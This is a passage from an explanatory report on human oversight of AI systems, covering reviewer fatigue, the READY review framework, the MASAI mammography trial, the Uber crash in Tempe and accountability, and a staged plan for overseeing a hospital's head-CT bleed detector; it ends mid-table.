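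Some of the evidence for approval fatigue comes from users' own accounts, such as a blog post that calls the approval loop "stultifying". These accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Mitchell and colleagues argue against the idea that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Their reasons are that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. One way users do adapt is by turning on automatic approval, which Anthropic's experienced users do more often than less experienced ones. This ends the fatigue by removing the requests, but users still need to notice mistakes.

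Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. They don't estimate how much each group would change the workload, but it is usually clear whether it would probably add work or remove it.

| Remedies | Examples | Likely effect on workload |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a view before seeing the agent's recommendation; explicit verification before a consequential action | Adds work to each decision |
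| Decision design | Limits within which the agent can act without approval; reviewing related actions as a batch; automated checks of things that need no judgement | Removes or combines decisions |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and overrides; planting known errors, which they call "canaries" | Adds some cases for the overseer, and analysis for someone else |
| Training and exercises | Doing the task without AI; learning to notice one's own fading attention | Takes time away from reviewing |
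| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks; rotation between tasks; shared shifts | Spreads the work over more people or hours |
| Role design | Choosing overseers with the right expertise; removing targets for output | Reduces the pressure to hurry |

They recommend combining several of these, partly because measures such as breaks, rotations and canaries still work after the overseer's judgement has slipped. A missed canary could, for example, trigger a break or a change of task. They also acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff who know managers watch their review times may leave a window open for longer. Early evidence also suggests that users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

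The order in which an organisation adopts these remedies matters. If an overseer has 43 seconds per output and must spend 30 of them writing down her own view first, she has 13 seconds left to check the AI's. If the organisation instead lets the agent handle 400 of the 500 outputs without approval, she has 3.6 minutes for each of the remaining 100, which is enough time to do both. But if 1 in 100 outputs is wrong and the errors are spread evenly, 4 of the day's 5 errors will be among the outputs that nobody reviews. Reducing her workload safely therefore depends on sending her the outputs most likely to be wrong.

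### Reporting burden beside reliability

READY, the framework from Scale AI that tests an agent together with a rule for human review, measures how well a system can do this. In its clinical-audit example, each agent states how confident it is in its answer. The rule accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues calculate the reliability of the whole arrangement as

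reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is the share of answers accepted automatically, *a* is the accuracy of those answers, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician resolves correctly. The framework reports this reliability together with 1 − *c*, the share of cases that people have to review.

Either number can be misleading on its own. Of the 16 systems tested against a 76% reliability target, GLM-5.2 needed the least review, at 10.9% of cases, but the evidence was too weak for it to qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a clinician, because it gave just five confidence values and none separated its good answers from its bad ones well enough.

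Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, the two systems with almost equal accuracy when working alone, needed clinicians to review 29.6% and 39.2% of cases, respectively. An overseer with six hours and 500 audits a day would have about 2 minutes 26 seconds for each of 148 cases with Claude Sonnet 5, about a third more than the 1 minute 50 seconds she would have for each of 196 cases with GPT-5.4.

Selecting cases this way also makes errors more common among the cases a person reviews. If Sonnet 5's overall accuracy was the same in both halves of the data, the published figures imply that roughly half of the audits it sent to clinicians were wrong, compared with about 27% of all its audits. However, about 16% of the audits accepted without review were also wrong, or about 57 of the 500 each day. That error rate is acceptable when the accuracy target is 76%, but a hospital looking for bleeds in the brain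 could not accept it.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that clinicians would resolve 90% of the cases they reviewed. Overall reliability therefore could not exceed 90%, because in their data the answers accepted without review were always less reliable than the clinicians. To reach a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases, and this rose to nearly all cases as the target approached 90%.

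Chatrath and colleagues' clinical-audit example assumes that clinicians resolve 90% of cases correctly, though the framework allows this success rate, *h*, to be measured and to vary with the review rule. To show how much the results depend on this assumption, they report the lowest *h* at which each system would still meet the target, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. If hurried clinicians resolved only 75% of cases correctly, only Sonnet 5 would meet it. *h* probably falls as the number of cases rises, so a system that needs a lot of review may tire the reviewers it depends on. The share of cases sent for review is also an incomplete measure of burden, since the cases an AI is unsure about are likely to take longer. Chatrath and colleagues want future evaluations to measure review time and success directly.

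### A trial in which AI reduced the workload

The strongest evidence that AI can relieve overseers comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, but a *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of experienced readers makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or screening with AI.

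Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported results from a breast cancer screening study in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In the study's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to read the images before turning on the AI's marks, which highlighted suspicious areas.

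| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings on difficult cases | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The 83 additional recalls made more work for the clinics that did the follow-up tests, but 76 of those recalls were of women who had cancer.

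Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more does not by itself show that a programme is safer. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening caught 80.5% of the known cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups.

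The difference in interval cancers, which news coverage described as a 12% reduction, could easily be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did establish that the AI group's rate was no more than 20% worse, the margin set in advance, which is a very good result for a change that removed nearly half the readings.

The radiologists do not seem to have approved the AI's output automatically. The software marked 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 38.9% of them, rejecting about 400 of the AI's strongest warnings. This is weaker evidence about the scans that the AI scored as low risk, where the danger is that radiologists look less carefully. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists because they expected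 this to reduce false alarms among low-risk scans and missed cancers among high-risk ones.

The researchers counted readings and consensus meetings but did not measure time or mental effort. A reading may be more tiring when no colleague will look at the same scan. Still, each reading in the AI group would have had to take 79% longer to cancel out the time saved, which seems unlikely.

### When staffing and volume change

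The 44% saving depends on how the Swedish programme worked. If a programme starts with two readers for every scan and keeps the second reader for a share *s* of them, then, leaving out consensus meetings,

saving = (1 − *s*) ÷ 2

In the trial, 7.2% of examinations scored 10, which gives a saving of 46%, close to the measured figure. If a different population or a software update raised that share to 30%, the saving would fall to 35%. Denmark's national programme reduced its readers' workload by 33.5%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. South Korea's programme already uses one reader per scan, so this kind of triage could not reduce the number of readings there. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a South Korean study in which AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8%.

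Even where AI does save time, radiologists may not end up with less work. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), Gommers suggests that AI could free them for other clinical tasks and shorten waiting times. That is a sensible use of scarce doctors, but it would fill the time AI saved. Demand for screening may also grow, since recent guidelines recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* predicts that this will increase the workload in programmes such as Germany's. Radiologists in these programmes already read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer.

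An invented department shows how quickly the relief can disappear.

| | Readings a year | Radiologists | Readings per radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100,000 | 20 | 5,000 |
| After AI removes 44% of readings | 56,000 | 20 | 2,800 |
| After eight radiologists move to other work | 56,000 | 12 | 4,667 |
| After screening expands by 30% | 72,800 | 12 | 6,067 |

By the end, AI still saves 44% of the readings the department would otherwise need, but each radiologist does 21% more readings than before AI was introduced, and most scans no longer have a second reader to catch what the first misses. The trial provides no evidence about safety under those conditions.

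The trial's radiologists also alternated between reading with AI and without it, rolling a die before each session to decide which. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of rotation to prevent fatigue and overreliance, and it also keeps up unaided skill. Most departments would drop this protection, and a department that uses AI for every scan would be asking its radiologists to work in a way that the trial did not test. A department with many trainees would also differ from the trial, where nearly all of the 16 readers had more than five years' screening experience and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year.

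Results may even have changed during the trial. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than standard screening among the first 80,000 women, but 29% more over the whole trial, so the increase must have been much larger among the later women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers were getting used to the AI, and perhaps trusting it more as they learned what happened to the women they recalled. Chance could also explain the change. Kristina Lång, who led the research, told ecancer that programmes introducing AI need continuous monitoring to see how its effects vary between regions and over time. To monitor workload, a department could start by recording how many scans each radiologist reads per session and how long she takes, then compare those figures with the conditions when it tested the team.

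## Who is accountable when responsibility is spread over the lifecycle?

If an overworked radiologist misses a bleed, an investigator who starts from the patient's record will find her first, because her name is on the report. Other people also helped to cause the miss, but their part in it is harder to trace. The manager's decision to cut the night rota is in the minutes of a meeting the year before. The AI provider's decision about how many false alarms to accept is in a technical file the hospital may never have seen, and some members of the committee that bought the tool have left.

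Accountability is broader than blame. *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum, 2020) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which accountability is owed to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a hospital board, that can question the explanation it receives and pass judgement. A person is to blame only if they did something wrong without a good excuse. A hospital can therefore ask the provider, the manager and the radiologist to explain their parts in a miss before it decides whether any of them was at fault.

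### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can end up protecting the technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the driver. When the whole system fails, the nearest operator takes the moral and legal blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and the system keeps its reputation. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, notes in its summary that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

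In *This morning's Observer column*, the journalist John Naughton applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver of an Uber test car. A few famous accidents can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. Blame sometimes goes elsewhere, as when US prosecutors charged Boeing itself with conspiracy to defraud the government after the two 737 MAX crashes.

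Another objection is that some operators deserve much of the blame they get. An operator who could easily have prevented a death is not a scapegoat just because other people contributed to it. The Uber crash is a good test of this objection because the operator broke a clear rule and her employer had made it unlikely that anyone would notice. Elish did not base the concept on this crash, which happened two years after the paper was first posted in April 2016.

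### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

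The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and it classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The car recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over, but the car did not alert the operator when that second began. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

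Video of the operator showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where investigators concluded she had put her phone. Her video-service account streamed a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

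When this operator began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made the recording simpler, and Uber said that using one operator per car let it run more test cars. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator, who sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It also removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to pay attention.

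Uber banned operators from using phones, and its cameras could have shown who was breaking the rule. But supervisors rarely checked the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash. Uber also encouraged operators to report one another, so taking the second person out of the car removed the colleague most likely to prompt a review.

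The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system, usually because it seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but the NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or developed effective ways to counter it.

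The NTSB also called one 26.5-second look away from the road a clear example of deliberate distraction. Complacency can still help explain why the driver was streaming television at the wheel, because people are more willing to look away on purpose from a car that usually drives itself well.

The official probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors listed by the NTSB were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, its lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, so its findings do not rank the parties by guilt.

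Prosecutors did have to decide who was guilty. Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. In her letter (Polk, 2019), she concluded that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but gave no reasons, and she returned the case to the local office for further review. Prosecutors later charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

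The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. That would have been closer to the truth when Uber used two operators, but by the night of the crash Uber had given her the second operator's work as well.

Her lawyers said that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. They also said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. She pleaded guilty, so these accounts were never tested at trial.

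Vasquez partly fits Elish's description, because prosecutors charged her and not Uber over the death, even though Uber's decisions had contributed to it, according to the NTSB. But she had more control than the description suggests, since an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash.

Safety investigators sometimes use a "substitution test", in which they ask whether other qualified people in the same position would have done the same thing. The 18 known violations show that Vasquez was not the only operator to use a phone, but they are not enough to tell whether most operators did, because Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation.

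### What a one-off assessment would have caught

A competent review before Uber tested the car on public roads could have found several of the technical problems. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians, but the software made no allowance for them. Reviewers could also have questioned the one-second delay and the decision to switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

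Arizona had no process for approving such tests. The NTSB recommended that the state create one and have experts assess how each developer planned to manage inattentive operators. So the investigators thought an assessment before testing was worthwhile, even in a case with so much neglect during use.

Vasquez would probably have passed a one-off assessment. She had completed at least three weeks of training, and Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. An assessment in the summer of 2017 would also have covered cars with two operators, an arrangement Uber dropped within months. Uber could have dealt with that by reassessing the risks when it changed the staffing, without monitoring anyone continuously.

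Only the video showed how Vasquez behaved on the road. A supervisor who checked ten random moments when the car was moving on her last trip would have had about a 98% chance (1 − 0.66^10) of catching her looking down at least once. Several such glances would have been a good reason to watch the rest of the video, though one would have proved little. Nobody has established whether she behaved the same way on earlier trips, so it is unclear whether spot checks would have identified her before the crash.

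Uber resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car. It also installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes only began to address the failures of oversight.

### Oversight while the system is in use

Many scholars fear that nobody would be accountable for a wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. Verdiesen and colleagues designed their Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework for these weapons. The framework divides control into three layers and three periods.

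| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Institutions supervise preparations and settle who must answer to whom | No process found | A forum can demand an explanation and impose sanctions |
| Socio-technical | Operators learn what the system can and cannot do, and set its limits | Operators understand what it is doing and can supervise it | Operators can assess what it did and account for it |
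| Technical | The system receives the right goals and limits from people | A feedback mechanism compares its output with those goals | People can retrieve and understand its output |

One cell of the framework is empty because Verdiesen and colleagues found no process, in the literature they reviewed, through which an institution oversees a system while operators are using it. They argue that this gap also weakens the later review, because without independent monitoring the forum may be unable to confirm what the operators did.

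The Tempe investigators did not have this problem, because the car's recordings let them reconstruct the trip to fractions of a second. The recordings would have been just as useful to a supervisor during testing, but Uber assigned nobody to check them regularly. An organisation can therefore have the gap even when it collects all the data it needs.

Verdiesen and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Robert Goodin, who argues that being responsible for an outcome includes checking from time to time that the process meant to produce it still works, and changing the process if it doesn't. On this view, a hospital that tells its radiologists to review the AI's output must also check that they have time to do so and that they catch errors.

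Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) suggest in *Human control of AI systems* that continuous auditing is a promising way to fill the gap. They add that general-purpose AI models go through the three periods faster than older systems because their providers update them regularly.

The periods are also harder to separate in a hospital than in a military operation. For the patient, an inquiry into a missed bleed comes after deployment, but the detector will read other people's scans the next morning. Investigators therefore need the power to suspend the detector as well as to punish whoever was at fault.

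### A rule, a working control and a record

Hardly anyone enforced Uber's phone ban. A legal commentary on Mondaq helps explain this kind of failure by separating three things that organisations often treat as a single "control". The stated control is what a policy requires, the working control is the mechanism that makes it happen, and the evidence is the record showing that the mechanism operated.

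| | Stated control | Working control | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's phone ban | Operators must not use phones while driving | Supervisors occasionally watched video, usually after a report | Records only of checks that found violations |
| Uber's drug testing | Tests before hiring, at random, on suspicion and after a crash | Uber tested sporadically | No test results for Vasquez, even after the crash |
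| A hospital's review of its bleeding detector | A radiologist checks every AI output | She has time to read the scan and can reject the output without penalty | Results from seeded cases and blind second readings, with the number of cases checked |

Drugs do not appear to have affected Vasquez's driving, since a police expert who examined her at the scene found no reason to test her. But the missing tests show that Uber had trouble enforcing more than just its phone rules.

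The commentary proposes eight elements for testing whether a control works: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. A hospital could follow one scan through its process and ask what prompts a review, who does it and what she can see. It would then ask whether she has the authority to reject the AI's output, whether she can do so before anyone acts on it, and what record she leaves. Finally, it would ask how it responds to errors and whether it uses what it learns from them. Uber's video checks mostly failed at the trigger, because they depended on somebody reporting a colleague.

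A signed radiology report is weak evidence that the radiologist's review works as a control. It shows that she approved the result, but she could have signed after searching the image carefully or just glancing at the AI's output.

### Can a human reviewer excuse a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then legitimise flawed algorithms, because officials can point to the human reviewer as a protection for the public. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that supplied the algorithm can also shift responsibility to that reviewer. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed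 oversight works, and get public approval for both before adopting the algorithm.

A weak check is better than none once an agency has decided to use a system, but the promise of a check may be the reason it decided to. Suppose an agency's old procedure wrongly refuses benefits to 40 applicants in 1,000. A new algorithm would wrongly refuse 100, so the agency approves it only on condition that staff review every refusal. If the reviewers catch 30 of those errors, 70 applicants are still wrongly refused, which is fewer than with the algorithm alone but 30 more than under the old procedure.

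A better reply to Green is that people's ability to oversee AI depends on the task. His pessimism would be hard to apply to the Swedish mammography trial, where radiologists often overruled the software's strongest warnings. But showing this took a large trial, which supports his demand for evidence that oversight works.

A similar dispute arose in medicine in May 2026, when Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argued in the BMJ that putting a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Doctors, they wrote, become the final guarantors of systems whose workings they cannot see, when they already have too little time for patients. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs.

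The example of a suspicious thyroid nodule also shows how liability can affect a doctor's judgement. If she dismisses the AI's warning and the nodule turns out to be cancer, she may be liable for the delay in treatment, and the warning may be in the records. If she accepts a false warning, she can say she followed the software.

A log of overrides is useful for accountability, but it can push doctors towards agreeing with the AI. A hospital can reduce this pressure by examining a sample of accepted outputs as closely as it examines overrides.

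Gonzalez and colleagues want people to sign off consequential decisions so that someone is responsible for them. A doctor may also have information about the patient that the software lacks. These are good reasons to have a doctor decide, but they do not show that she will catch the AI's errors. Toro-Tobon and his colleagues object to the idea that hospitals can rely on her as a failsafe. The two positions are compatible if the doctor answers for her own judgement, while the hospital and the provider answer for how well her review catches the AI's errors.

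Seeded cases can help separate these responsibilities. Suppose they show that a hospital's radiologists catch 6 of every 10 bleeds the AI misses. If the hospital knows this and keeps using the tool in the same way, it has accepted that the radiologists will miss the other 4. It should not treat each miss as an unexpected lapse by whoever was on duty.

A particular radiologist may still have been careless, and the hospital can use the substitution test to find out. It could mix the missed scan, with the same AI output, into the ordinary worklists of ten colleagues and see how many find the bleed. If nine do, the hospital should ask the original radiologist why she missed it. If only three do, it should look at the tool, the screen and the workload first. The colleagues need to be about as busy as she was and must not know that they are rereading a missed case.

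### Dividing responsibility for the head CT team

The table below shows one way for the hospital and its provider to divide these responsibilities, although local law may require something different. The radiologist decides about individual scans, and other people are accountable for the conditions in which she works. The person who can stop the tool's use needs a deputy at night and should not have to wait for the provider to agree. The record of routine checks includes those that found nothing wrong, so that the hospital, unlike Uber, can show how often it checked.

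| Stage | Who decides | Who must be told | Who can stop use | What record is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The provider's product safety lead | Hospitals considering the tool | The provider, by withholding the product | Test results, known weaknesses and assumptions about how radiologists will use the tool |
| Purchase and launch | The hospital's medical director | Radiologists, emergency doctors and the provider | The medical director | Results of the local trial, and the staffing and scanners that the approval assumes |
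| Reading a scan | The radiologist on duty | The doctor treating the patient | The radiologist for that scan; the head of radiology or a deputy for the whole tool | The AI's output and software version, the radiologist's report and the times of both |
| Routine checks during use | The head of radiology | Radiologists, the medical director and the provider | The head of radiology or the medical director | The number of cases checked, the errors found and the action taken |
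| A change in software, scanners or staffing | The medical director | Radiologists and the provider, before the change | The medical director | What changed, and which earlier assumptions staff tested again |
| After a missed bleed | An investigator from outside the department | The patient or family, the provider and, where the law requires it, the regulator | The medical director or the regulator | A timeline that includes decisions about design, purchase and staffing as well as the final reading |

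## What should be done at design, at deployment and during use?

Once the hospital has decided who is accountable for its bleeding detector, those people need a programme of work that starts before the purchase and continues as long as radiologists use the tool.

Hospitals have plenty of advice on overseeing human-AI teams, but few results that show whether it works. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review published in July 2026, found that studies repeatedly called for named owners, feedback channels and plans for retiring a model, but it found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice. Evidence supports some steps in the programme below, and others rest on expert judgement.

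| Stage | Step | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Divide the task, list possible failures, write down assumptions | Expert judgement, backed by accidents in which an assumption about people proved wrong |
| Design | Build in logs and a way to stop | Expert judgement; the Tempe recordings showed how much logs help investigators |
| Deployment | Run the AI silently | Worked examples from hospitals, without comparison groups |
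| Deployment | Train users | Indirect evidence that feedback helps; nobody has tested the full sequence |
| Deployment | Record baselines | The Polish colonoscopy study, which needed figures from before the AI to detect a fall |
| Deployment | Widen use through gates | Expert judgement, with statistics to show how often a gate lets a bad team through |
| Use | Track seeded cases on an alarm chart | Mathematics for the chart, judgement for its settings |
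| Use | Revalidate after certain events | Evidence that new software and new image formats can change results; judgement for the rest of the list |

Suppose the hospital has ten radiologists and reads 500 head scans a month. Fifty of the scans show a bleed, and the AI misses about 1 in 10 of these.

### Design: writing down what the team depends on

The hospital and the provider first divide the task. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, recommend settling a "collaboration agreement" in advance. It covers what the AI sees first, which cases go to someone else and what triggers a human override. They also suggest two score thresholds with a grey zone between them. They have not tested their proposed framework, TRIAD, as a whole.

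For head CT, the agreement might put scans scoring above 70% at the top of the list, leave scans below 20% in order of arrival, and mark those in between as "uncertain". The radiologist reads every scan in full whatever its score. If she rejects a score above 70%, a second radiologist also reads the scan. Before adopting the second-reader rule, the hospital should estimate how often it will apply, because staff will soon stop following a rule that requires 30 extra readings a night.

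The next step is to list ways the team could fail, which is best done where the team will work. The National Academies committee describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons its developers discovered only in the field. The committee contrasts this with successful clinical tools whose developers consulted users repeatedly throughout.

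Each possible failure points to an assumption that later stages can test.

| How the team could fail | What the plan assumes | Check at deployment | Check during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI misses a bleed and the radiologist skims the scan | Radiologists read unflagged scans in full | Seeded cases, and reading times with and without the AI | The same, compared with the baseline |
| The AI performs badly on local scans | They resemble the scans the provider tested | A silent run | Audits, and the share of scans flagged |
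| An unflagged bleed waits behind flagged scans | The new order never delays a scan dangerously | Replay the worklist in the AI's order during the silent run | Longest wait for an unflagged emergency scan |
| A tired radiologist gives in to the AI | She has time to disagree | Workload scores and scans per session | The same, especially at night |
| The AI goes down and detection suffers | Radiologists can still work without it | Detection rates before launch | Regular sessions without the AI |

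The committee also wants organisations to map which later processes would suffer if the AI failed. For example, the stroke team may come to expect a phone call within minutes of any bleed. A night without the AI would then slow treatment even if the radiologists read scans as well as ever.

The log needs to include the order of the worklist as well as a record for each scan, so that staff can check how long unflagged scans waited. Lee suggests also counting the cases where a rule required someone to escalate and nobody did. The hospital can count these without knowing the right diagnosis, so it could learn within days that radiologists were ignoring the second-reader rule.

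The off switch should return the worklist to order of arrival without shutting down anything else. Staff should rehearse using it, including once at night, because the night shift must be able to find it when the daytime IT manager is away.

### Deployment: running the AI silently first

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the AI analyses real cases as they arrive, but the people treating the patients don't see its output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe one in *The silent trial*. Their team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children had built a model that used ultrasound images to predict which children with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage.

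The model scored 0.90 on images held back from the original data. This score, called AUROC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen blocked kidney above a randomly chosen unblocked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Between August and December 2020, the team ran the model silently on 523 kidneys from 150 new patients, and its score fell to 0.50. At the chosen cut-off, it classified every kidney as blocked.

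The researchers first suspected the patients, who were younger than the original ones and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Adding age and side to the model raised the score only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the score rose to about 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it scored 0.91 or 0.92 depending on the version. They needed the second trial because they had used the first to find the fault, so a good score on the first would have proved little.

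This evidence comes from one model at the hospital that built it. But the silent trial revealed a complete failure that the archive test had missed, and it did so without affecting any patient's care. A hospital that buys its detector could find the same fault, but it would probably need the provider to repair it.

In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap in how AI enters clinics, and propose silent trials to fill it. Existing trials vary widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the AI's outputs against what was clinically true, and relatively few discussed how people would interact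 with the tool. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, calls the lack of guidance concerning.

A silent trial can't show whether radiologists will rely on the AI appropriately, because they never see its output. The hospital can still use the trial to prepare for that question by recording how quickly and accurately radiologists read without the AI, and by replaying the worklist in the AI's order to see which patients would have waited longer.

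The run should last long enough to collect some errors. After one month and 50 bleeds, 5 misses would put the AI's true miss rate somewhere between about 4% and 21%. After three months and 150 bleeds, 15 misses would narrow that to between 6% and 16%. To find the misses, the hospital compares the AI's answers with the signed reports and asks another radiologist to settle the disagreements. That radiologist should also read a random sample of scans on which the AI and the report agreed.

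Rare problems may not come up in three months. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* therefore calls for documented stress tests before the next stage, using difficult inputs such as images with severe metal artefacts. For head CT, these could be scans of patients with surgical clips or scans badly blurred by movement.

### Deployment: training people to expect the AI's mistakes

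Lee proposes a three-part training sequence: Understand, Control and Improve. In the first part, users learn when the AI fails by practising on a curated set of its failures and on pairs of cases in which a small change to the input reverses its answer. The silent run gives the hospital real failures from its own scanners. A radiologist could read each case with the AI's output showing, give her answer and then learn the correct one. The experiments that Berger and colleagues reviewed suggest that this feedback matters.

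In the Control part, users learn when to accept the AI's advice, when to question it and how to intervene. Lee suggests giving them a "calibration card", a short summary of where the AI is reliable and where they should double-check it. The card can include "regions of no use", where they should disregard the AI. For the hospital, these might include scans taken in the week after brain surgery. Lee also wants "safe levers", controls that let users adjust the AI within limits, preview the effect of each change and undo it. Each change would be recorded.

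The Improve stage continues after launch. Staff add newly discovered failures to the training set and revise the card, the thresholds and the rules. Lee would also repeat the reliance measures in later sessions to check whether the training has lasted, and after each model update to check whether it still applies.

The sequence draws on earlier studies of how clinicians learn to use AI, but Lee calls the measurement framework a starting point that needs validation in particular fields. Training may also not be enough. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all taken a course on AI, but they still did much worse when the AI's advice was wrong. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course.

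Lee suggests ending a user's training when her reliance on the AI is stable and well calibrated, which is hard to establish for one person. A radiologist who rejects the AI's error in all 20 practice cases could still accept as many as 14% of such errors in the long run, by the same calculation that applied to small validation tests. Rejecting all 20 errors is a reasonable condition for starting work with the tool, but the hospital still has to measure her reliance afterwards.

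### Deployment: widening use through gates

Li and colleagues recommend introducing an AI tool in stages, with limits that the hospital registers beforehand. The hospital might use the following gates (the numbers are illustrative).

| Stage | Who sees the AI's output | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|
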